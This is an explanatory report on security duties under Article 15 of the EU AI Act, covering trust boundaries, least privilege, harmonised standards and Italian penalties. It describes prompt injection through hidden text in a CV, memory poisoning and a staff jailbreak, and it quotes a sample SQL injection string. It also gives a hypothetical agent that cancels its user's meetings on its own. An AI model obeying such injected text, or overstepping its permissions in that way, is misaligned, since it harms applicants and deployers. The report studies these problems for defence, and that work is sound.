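# Security of high-risk AI systems: robustness requirements, trust boundaries and least-privilege access

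## The parts of a high-risk AI system and the security principles that apply to them

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to guide a surgical robot. Article 15 requires these systems to be robust, meaning able to withstand errors and faults, and secure against outsiders who try to tamper with them. The Act does not define these requirements in engineering terms, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier legal work paid them little attention. However, computer security has had principles for protecting shared machines since the early 1970s, and many of the protections that engineers now propose for AI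 systems are based on them.

### Which systems count as high-risk, and who answers for them

The Act defines AI systems broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers both a credit scorer trained on past loans and an assistant that runs on a large language model. In both cases, the *model* is the component produced by training, and the *system* also includes the data stores, interfaces, tools and software around it. Most of the security questions concern the whole system.

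An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. It qualifies if it is a safety component of a product that EU legislation already regulates, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. The Commission says both conditions must be met, so a regulated product that needs no outside assessment does not qualify this way. Medical devices, toys and lifts are among the regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system also qualifies if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes uses in recruitment, creditworthiness, education, migration and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan,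 and the AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The Act does not class a system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify for this exemption, a system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission was due to explain these rules by 2 February 2026, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May.

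The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a tool that scores candidates and proposes a shortlist as high-risk, even where recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. It exempts a tool that files the contents of CVs in a searchable database. It also exempts one that schedules interviews, although that tool takes in preferences that candidates supply and connects to the company's calendar. None of the conditions for exemption concerns whether strangers can feed the system text or whether the system has access to anything valuable, so an exempt scheduler may be as exposed to attack as a high-risk ranking tool.

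The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. Legal 500 explains that a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

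Two parties carry most of the responsibility. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The company may have licensed its language model from someone else, in which case the Act calls it a "downstream provider". Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's transparency guidelines, reports that the test for being a deployer is responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The supermarket chain can therefore be a deployer even if it cannot change the model or inspect its filters.

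### The parts, and who can write to them

If the ranking tool runs on a language model and can also look things up, email candidates and book interviews, it is an *agent*. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI model that works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a function outside itself. The model outputs text in an agreed format that names the function and its arguments ("send_email", an address, a message). Ordinary software reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues.

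Knowing who can write to each part of a high-risk AI system is useful because anyone with write access to a part can try to attack the system through it.

| Part | In the recruitment agent | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past applications and hiring outcomes; the text behind the underlying language model | The provider and its suppliers; for text from the web, anyone who publishes there |
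| Model | The numerical parameters that training produced | The provider and the model's original developer |
| Inputs | CVs, cover letters, the recruiter's request | Applicants and recruiters |
| Retrieved documents | Job descriptions, internal policies, web pages about a candidate | The deployer's staff; for web pages, anyone |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next | The agent, and through it the author of any text it took notes on |
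| Tools | Email, calendar, applicant database | Whoever makes or configures the tool; for its results, whoever can write to the source behind it |
| Credentials | The passwords and access tokens with which tools log in | The deployer's administrators |
| Human operators | The recruiters who act on the ranking | Anyone whose words reach their screen, the model's output included |

Many high-risk systems have fewer parts. A conventional credit scorer has training data, a model, inputs, credentials and staff, but it has no memory for an attacker to corrupt or email account to misuse.

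The Act uses broader categories than the table. It defines *input data* as data that someone provides to a system or that the system acquires directly, and on which the system bases an output. A recruiter's instruction, an applicant's CV and a web page that the agent fetched all fit that definition. They differ greatly for security purposes, because the recruiter works for the deployer, while anybody could have written the web page.

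Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks these writers by trust, with the developer first, followed by the operator who configures the deployment, the user, and finally the environment, which covers web pages, emails and anything else a tool returns. Other agents get only as much trust as their role warrants, and suppliers of models and packages get none by default. According to Chu, most agents implicitly reverse this order by treating what a tool returns as authoritative. Chu traces every attack on the tool layer in a survey of 116 papers to that reversal. One person classified the papers, so the word "every" deserves some caution, but the pattern is easy to recognise in the recruitment agent, where a web page seems authoritative because it arrives through a search tool that the provider built and trusts, even though the page's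 author has no such authority.

A hostile passage that gets into an agent's memory may do nothing until a later session, perhaps weeks afterwards. The write and the read each look ordinary, and, as Chu points out, no single session contains evidence of both. Credentials add a further risk because an attacker who steers the agent's tool calls can use every account the tools can log in to, without stealing the credentials.

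### The classical principles

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, so the system needs a check there. For example, a web page can load code from people the user has never heard of, and the browser confines that code so that it cannot read the user's files. Finding the boundaries is a separate design task, and the principles below concern what should happen at them.

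The *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, introduced the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access against a policy. The system must invoke it for every access, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. The standard example is in an operating system. When a program asks to open a file, a component deep inside the system checks the request against the file's list of permitted users, and the program has no other way to reach the disk. Microsoft designed the Windows NT line around such a monitor, while Windows 3.x and 9x had none.

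Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification. It lists eight design principles, three of which come up often in work on AI agents.

- *Least privilege*: each component gets only the access that its present task needs. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* put it as "Operate with the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done." A torch app on a phone has no business with the contact list, and Android's permission system lets the phone refuse it.
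- *Complete mediation*: the system checks every access to every object. A website that checks the password on its front page but hands an invoice to anyone who types the invoice's address breaks this rule.
- *Fail-safe defaults*: access depends on explicit permission, so anything that nobody thought about stays shut. A firewall that blocks every port except those an administrator has opened works this way. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as its illustration: outsiders cannot come in by it at all, and insiders may use it only in an emergency.

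These principles all assume that some part of the system behaves predictably. Security engineers call that part the *trusted computing base*, and they try to keep it small. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a processor that can mark a region of memory as non-executable. The processor will not run anything an attacker writes there, and other defences can rely on this.

### Why a language model strains these principles

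A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The provider's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV are all part of that sequence. If the CV contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling the system to rank this candidate first, the model may follow it. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author had no authority to give one. It is *direct* when the text is in the user's own message and *indirect* when, as here, the text is in other content that the model processes.

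Databases once had a similar vulnerability. A careless program builds an SQL query by pasting a visitor's input into a template, such as `SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every applicant. Programmers fixed this by adopting *parameterised queries*, not by getting better at spotting suspicious names. The database receives a query with a gap in it and works out the query's structure before inserting the visitor's input, so the input can only be a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar history for buffer overflows and malicious scripts in web pages, and concludes that in each case "detection lost and structure won". Its table of these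 vulnerabilities lists the fix for prompt injection as "(open)".

The fix for SQL injection relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell a command from a value. English has no grammar that does this, so the fix does not carry over to language models. Developers can mark off the applicant's text and train a model to give it less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text and does not prevent it from doing so. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not separate instructions from data in a usable way, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

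The SQL comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is. A name in a database never needs to act as a command, whereas an agent often ought to follow instructions it comes across. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which is useful only if it changes what the agent does. They also imagine an agent that is asked to summarise a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A filter that blocked every instruction in outside content would prevent much legitimate work.

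Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the permissions it needs depend on what the user has just asked it to do. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in its comment box, and it should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's context before setting them is secure but discards useful information. If the context is kept, it may already contain a stranger's text when the new permissions are set.

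Complete mediation requires a point where every access can be checked, and an agent may not have a good one. For example, some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly useless because a click can open a harmless menu or send a payment.

Letting the model itself do the checking conflicts most plainly with Anderson, because nobody can verify a large language model in the way he had in mind, and its answers can vary from one run to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. That rate might be tolerable against random accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For real attackers it would probably be higher, because they learn from their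 failures.

Prompt injection might only make a chatbot write a bad sentence, but it can make an agent call a tool. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV may then get an interview, or other applicants' files. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation, meaning what the system lets the model do regardless of the text it has read.

### Two separate questions

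The law partly determines what a high-risk system must withstand, and the rest comes from working out what each writer in the table above could do. Testing is needed to find out whether a given protection works, and the results depend heavily on the testers' methods. Many published tests use a fixed collection of attacks written before the defence existed. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

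A defence can do well on a fixed test and still fail against attacks that adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that rely on the model or on a filter. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. Defences that ordinary software enforces from outside the model have so far faced mostly fixed tests. They may well be harder to beat, but a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of that, since most of the twelve had low rates too.

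## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 is only five paragraphs long and sets no numerical thresholds, so providers must work out for themselves how accurate, robust and secure a system has to be, and be able to justify their answer. Some of the wording is ambiguous, which leaves it unclear which duty certain failures breach, or whether they breach any.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring consistency as machine learning researchers often do, by the variance of a metric, meaning how far it strays from its average over time. A credit scorer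 whose accuracy swings between 70% and 95% from month to month has a high variance, while one that stays near 90% has a low one. Some variation is unavoidable, so someone still has to decide how much is too much. Low variance alone is also not enough, because a scorer that gets half its cases wrong every month has low variance too.

Keeping security consistent can require changing the system. A filter that behaves identically for two years can become less secure as attackers learn to get round it. A provider that takes "consistently" to mean "without changing anything" will probably end up in breach of Article 15.

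Article 15 uses the word "lifecycle" where other parts of the Act use "lifetime", and the two may be synonyms. Nolte and colleagues also consider whether "lifetime" covers the period of operation while "lifecycle" runs from design to retirement. Article 2(8) exempts systems still in development or testing unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so a laboratory prototype cannot breach Article 15. If "lifecycle" does include design, providers should still think about these requirements at that stage, which would fit the phrase "designed and developed" in paragraph 1.

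Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity, which has to fall under the last category.

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider chooses the metrics, and this choice can also affect how robust the system appears, because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary test data and altered data. Suppose a credit scorer assesses 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 will default. On ordinary data it catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 10 good borrowers, so it is right in 980 cases, or 98%. When the bank changes its application form, the scorer catches only 20 of the 50 and still wrongly flags 10, so its accuracy falls to 96%.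 A provider could report a loss of two percentage points, although the share of defaulters caught has halved from 80% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to tell providers how to choose a metric, and results like this are a good reason for such guidance. They also read Annex IV of the Act as requiring both an overall accuracy figure and separate figures for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

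For robustness, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. If a system continues to learn after release, they must also prevent its biased outputs from distorting what it learns next.

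Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. Systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and so change what the system is used for, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of AI-specific problems:

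- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components that go into the system
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs that someone designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information about the training data or the model
- "model flaws", which the Act does not explain

Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but the attack fits fairly well under inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Nolte and colleagues treat the article's list of attacks as non-exhaustive in any case.

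### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintended causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. The 2019 European ethics guidelines, on which the Act builds, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness". The Commission's first draft of the Act was the first official document to move attacks under cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still puts resilience to attack under technical robustness, apparently as a leftover.

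The AI Act treats accidental damage, such as a burst pipe in the server room, as a matter of robustness. This differs from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as protection against anything that could damage or disrupt network and information systems, including accidents. A specialist who uses that definition will expect cybersecurity to cover the burst pipe.

The wording of Article 15 mostly supports the split between "unintended" and "deliberate" causes, but it doesn't match it exactly. Paragraph 4 is not limited to accidents. Paragraph 5 covers only deliberate acts by unauthorised third parties, so it does not obviously cover sabotage by the provider's own engineer. Nolte and colleagues describe the attackers as "malicious", but paragraph 5 uses the word "unauthorised". A student who fools an exam-scoring system for a bet may have no malicious intent, but the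 provider must still protect the system from her.

### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act is stricter about robustness than about security, and suggest this is because providers can mostly control errors and faults but not attackers.

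I doubt this matters much. Paragraph 4 also covers errors in the environment, and a provider has no more control over a hospital's failing network than over a hacker. Paragraph 5 is also more demanding in its details, because it lists the kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, while paragraph 4 makes redundancy optional.

Articles 8 and 9, as Nolte and colleagues describe them, also help clarify what Article 15 requires. Article 8(1) ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires continuous risk management. Article 9(4) lets the provider balance the measures for one requirement against those for another, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. "As resilient as possible" therefore cannot mean that a provider must spend without limit or ruin a diagnostic tool's accuracy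 for slightly more fault tolerance. Nor can it mean that a system must be immune to attack, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

The state of the art and acceptable risk are separate tests, and a system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a provider installs the best available filter against prompt injection, but determined attackers still get through most of the time. The provider has kept up with the state of the art in filters. But if the agent behind the filter can email every applicant's file to a stranger, the remaining risk may still be unacceptable, and the provider may have to remove the email tool. The provider must also reassess the level of protection as the state of the art changes, because a level that was appropriate at launch may not be two years later.

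### Components, vulnerabilities and flaws

Article 15 applies to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must therefore assess each component separately and combine the results to judge the system. They base this on paragraph 5, which mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model.

Nolte and colleagues' reading is sensible as engineering advice, but the text does not quite require it. The obligation in both paragraphs falls on the "system", and the words "where appropriate" qualify the list of targets. Combining the results of separate component tests can also mislead. In a recruitment agent, the applicant database may check passwords correctly and the email tool may send exactly the messages the model generates. Both pass their own tests, but connecting them through a model that also reads CVs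 from strangers creates a danger. Conversely, a system with an unreliable sensor may be robust if it has a second one. Nolte and colleagues mention such interdependencies as a difficulty, and a provider that tested only the components would miss them.

Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is "AI-specific" by imagining that the AI model is replaced with a non-AI one, such as a set of rules written by human experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. A stolen administrator password would work just as well after the replacement, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. An image with a few altered pixels that makes a classifier mistake a tumour for healthy tissue exploits what the classifier learned, so that vulnerability is AI-specific.

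The test gives less clear answers for agents. For example, an agent may use an email account with far more access than it needs. Replacing the model with fixed rules leaves the excess access in place, which suggests an ordinary vulnerability. But fixed rules would never follow a stranger's instruction to use that access, so the danger comes from the access and the model together. The classification rarely decides whether the provider has a duty. Nolte and colleagues regard AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities, and the first sentence of paragraph 5 covers all system vulnerabilities.

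"Model flaws" is the vaguest item in paragraph 5. Programmers usually use "flaw" to mean a coding mistake, but the other items in the list are attacks that work even against models with no coding mistakes. Nolte and colleagues propose to read the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading keeps the term within cybersecurity, where the drafters put it, but adds little, because a flaw that lets someone exploit a vulnerability is nearly a vulnerability itself. Standards or guidelines will have to give the term a distinct meaning.

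Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The General Data Protection Regulation and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important organisations, both require organisational security measures as well. Nolte and colleagues think this omission matters less because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

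That helps only at the deployer's end, not with a provider that lets forty contractors edit the training data. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 is a better answer because it requires a result, namely that the system be resilient. If the contractors' access makes the data easy to poison, the provider has not achieved that result, however good its technical solutions are.

### A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV

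The Act does not make clear whether Article 15(5) covers a job applicant who writes "rank this candidate first" in white text on her CV, or how to treat an agent that oversteps its authority when no attacker is involved. This report's answers to both questions are its own reading and do not come from any court or official guidance.

The applicant is clearly a third party, since she works for neither the provider nor the deployer. Whether she is "unauthorised" is less clear, because she uploaded her CV at the supermarket chain's invitation and did not guess a password or enter any part of the system that was closed to her.

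"Unauthorised" in paragraph 5 makes more sense if it means lacking authority for the change a person tried to bring about, rather than lacking permission to use the system at all. On that reading, paragraph 5 covers the applicant, because the chain allowed her to supply facts about herself for assessment but nobody allowed her to tell the tool how to rank them. The narrower reading would exclude her. Under it, the paragraph's item on inputs designed to make a model err would also cover very little in any system that takes input from the public, because the people who submit such inputs often have every right to submit something. Loan applicants may fill in loan forms, for example, and students may hand in exam scripts.

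An attempt to alter the output counts under Article 15 only if the person exploits a vulnerability, so writing a good CV to get a higher ranking does not count. A good CV affects the ranking through the qualities that the tool is supposed to assess, whereas the hidden sentence affects it because the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data. Copying the whole job advertisement into the CV in white text falls somewhere in between. It would also fool a simple keyword counter, so it is not AI-specific on the test that Nolte and colleagues propose, but it still exploits a weakness in the system.

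The word "attempts" implies a purpose, so whether paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 applies can depend on intent. If an applicant downloads a CV template without knowing that it contains an injected instruction, paragraph 5 still applies because the template's author made the attempt. If a security researcher's CV quotes an injected instruction as an example of her work and the tool obeys it, nobody attempted anything, and the failure looks like an error under paragraph 4. The provider has the same defect to repair in both cases.

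A recruiter who tricks the tool into revealing files she has no right to see is harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safety constraints, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. But this recruiter works for the deployer and has a valid account, so "third party" does not describe her well. The provider would still be unwise to ignore her, because the risk management that Article 9 requires should cover misuse by staff.

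### An agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker present

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to book interviews with five candidates. Her calendar is full, so the agent cancels her other meetings to make room. Paragraph 5 does not apply because nobody attacked the system. Paragraph 4 covers the cancellations only if they were an error, a fault or an inconsistency.

It was arguably none of these, because nothing broke. The model produced a workable plan, the calendar carried out valid requests, and the agent's credentials permitted it to cancel meetings. Engineers tend to use "fault" for a defect in a component and "resilience" for the ability to keep working despite one. Redundancy, the only technique that paragraph 4 names, may not help either, because a backup copy of the same model might well cancel the same meetings.

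But paragraph 4 also covers "errors", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so errors can be judged against that purpose. A booking assistant that clears its user's calendar for the week has not achieved its purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gives some further support for this reading. Its recital 37 includes "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. This support is limited because recitals are not binding, and this one lists unpredictable behaviour alongside poor robustness, not as a form of it. The same regulation includes "Agentic AI" among the technologies that assessment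 bodies can apply to assess, so legislators evidently expected some high-risk systems to be agents.

I think the best reading of paragraph 4 is that the agent commits an error when it crosses a limit set in the system's stated purpose, its instructions for use or the deployer's settings. If nobody had set a limit, it is hard to say what the agent got wrong. The provider made the mistake earlier, by giving the agent the power to cancel meetings without considering how it might use that power. This is a failure of risk management under Article 9, so a provider gains nothing by keeping the limits vague.

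If paragraph 4 applies, the provider must take organisational measures, such as designing the agent so that a member of staff approves each cancellation. The provider also cannot rely on a cybersecurity certificate, because such certificates count only towards the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### Certification under other laws

The Cybersecurity Act, which sets up European certification schemes, is one of two other EU laws that can help a provider show that it meets those cybersecurity requirements. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. If it covers encryption and access control but not poisoned training data, the provider must show in some other way that the system meets the requirements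 on poisoned data.

The Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as threats, so a certificate under it may well cover protection against them. The AI Act puts accidents under robustness, and under Article 42(2) a certificate does not count toward the robustness requirements. A provider with a certificate covering its backup systems could therefore still have to show again, under Article 15(4), that they are adequate.

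The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 if the system and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. This applies only as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. In that declaration, the manufacturer states that its product complies.

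The Digital Omnibus did not change either arrangement in substance. It kept Article 42(2) and added Article 42(3), which repeats the Cyber Resilience Act's rule in the AI Act. The new paragraph omits the phrase limiting the benefit to what the declaration covers, but it applies only where the conditions of Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act are met. According to recital 19, the aim was to make the link between the two laws more visible without affecting how they interact.

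The Omnibus changed whether Article 15 applies to some products. Machinery is now among the products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own legislation. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, toys and other products that remain directly under the Act, the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

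### Dates, penalties and guidance

Article 15 will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a provider sells a CV-ranking tool to one supermarket chain in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to another chain in 2029 without meeting Article 15, as long as the design hasn't changed significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

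The Omnibus does not define a "significant" change. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment agent would seem to qualify, since the model determines most of the tool's behaviour. Adding a filter against injected instructions might not. Unfortunately, a provider who redesigns an old system to make it safer may lose the exemption, while one who leaves it unchanged keeps it.

In Italy, criminal penalties took effect before Article 15 itself. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 came into force on 30 September and added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law-firm summary of the decree, sets out the offences. Anyone who intentionally omits the technical security measures required for a high-risk system, or human oversight measures, faces one to five years in prison if this endangers life or safety, and two to eight years if it endangers the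 security of the State. Gross negligence carries a reduced sentence. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years if it endangers life or safety, and three to ten if it endangers the State. A professional user who intentionally omits human oversight also commits an offence if danger results. Companies face fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas", the unit Italian law uses for such penalties.

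Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* stresses that the offences require danger but not actual harm. They are still narrower than Article 15, which also protects fundamental rights. Staff at the maker of an insecure surgical system could go to prison, but an insecure CV-ranking tool would rarely endanger anyone's life. For the same reason, the tampering offence is unlikely to apply to the applicant with the white text.

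It is uncertain which technical measures Italian law "requires" before Article 15 applies. Other legislation, such as the rules on medical devices, may require some. Prosecution would be harder if a system's only security obligations came from the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree also gives victims new help in the civil courts by providing for disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption that the AI system caused the damage.

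Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the Omnibus kept that duty without setting a deadline. Separate guidelines on how the Act's risk and quality management fits with product legislation are due by 1 August 2027. The Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, though Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on compliance would follow. Guidelines on the Act's transparency rules appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026, as Jones Walker noted. No guidelines on Article 15 have turned up so far, so for now providers must look mainly to the technical standards to learn what "appropriate" means, and most of those standards are still in development.

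## How standards turn the requirements into checks

The AI Act leaves most of the engineering detail of Article 15 to *harmonised standards*. These are European standards that the Commission requests from recognised standards bodies and, if it approves them, cites in the Official Journal. The first standard for the Act was cited in November 2026 and covers quality management. The cybersecurity standard is a draft and covers only attacks specific to AI, so it excludes conventional security, including much of what engineers mean by least privilege.

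### What a provider gains from following a standard

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards. Suppose an authority doubts that a CV-ranking tool is secure enough. If the provider followed a cited standard that covers the point, the authority has to show that the tool still breaches the Act. If no cited standard covers it, the provider has to show that its tests and protections were appropriate. Providers may also prove compliance without following a standard.

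The Commission requested standards in ten areas from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Article 15 groups together, are separate items on the list. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

The standard the Commission has cited is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. A provider that meets the standard still gets no presumption that its CV-ranking tool can withstand an attack, because that requirement is in Article 15.

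In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for Article 17. It said that "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the Act, and that the management systems they describe have different objectives.

### From circumstances to measures

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The full text is for sale, but a free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The table of contents lists a separate clause for each step the provider takes. The provider first determines the circumstances in which the system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities and then threats, works out which risks are relevant, and finally selects measures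 against them.

For the recruitment agent, the circumstances include the assets worth protecting, such as the applicant database, and the fact that anyone can submit a CV. One vulnerability is that the model may follow an instruction in a CV, and the matching threat is an applicant who hides one there. The provider judges how likely such an attack is and how much damage it could do, then chooses measures accordingly.

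The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a subsection linking them to the other steps, and a later clause covers documenting each step. An assessor should therefore be able to trace every measure to a reason and notice any threat that has no measure against it. This makes it harder for a provider to buy a filter first and then describe only the risks it addresses.

The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk could distort the results. It is based on the size and probability of a loss or disruption, and a note refers to harm to an organisation, whereas the AI Act mainly addresses harm to people. If hidden text moves an unsuitable applicant to the top of the list, the supermarket chain may lose very little, but a better applicant misses out on the job. A provider that counted only the chain's losses would rate this risk far too low.

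The draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its methods are meant to feed into the wider risk management that the Act requires. The note, which the drafters based on a general information-security standard, may therefore cause few problems. But the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly over the meaning of risk, so the drafters would do well to fix the note.

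### The grid of attacks and measures

Clause 10 of prEN 18282 closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). For each of the article's five classes of problem, from data poisoning to model flaws, the clause has subsections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

A credit scorer with poisoned training data can illustrate the five verbs, though these examples are not from the draft. The provider might prevent poisoning by restricting who can add loan records, and detect it by looking for groups of implausible records. It might respond by halting retraining, and resolve the problem by removing the bad records and training the model again. The draft defines a "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. For the credit scorer, this could mean requiring staff to approve large loans, so that a poisoned model cannot grant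 them alone.

Some of the draft's definitions are broader or clearer than the Act's wording:

- Data poisoning includes tampering with data that the system retrieves while in use, as well as its training data. A corrupted policy document that a recruitment agent looks up would count.
- Confidentiality attacks include extracting a system's standing instructions.
- A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. A note adds that such flaws exist independently of attacks.
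- Measures can be organisational as well as technical, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions.

The definition of a model flaw partly explains a term that the Act leaves undefined. It is still a little confused, because a weakness that exists independently of attacks should count as a model flaw even without an attacker.

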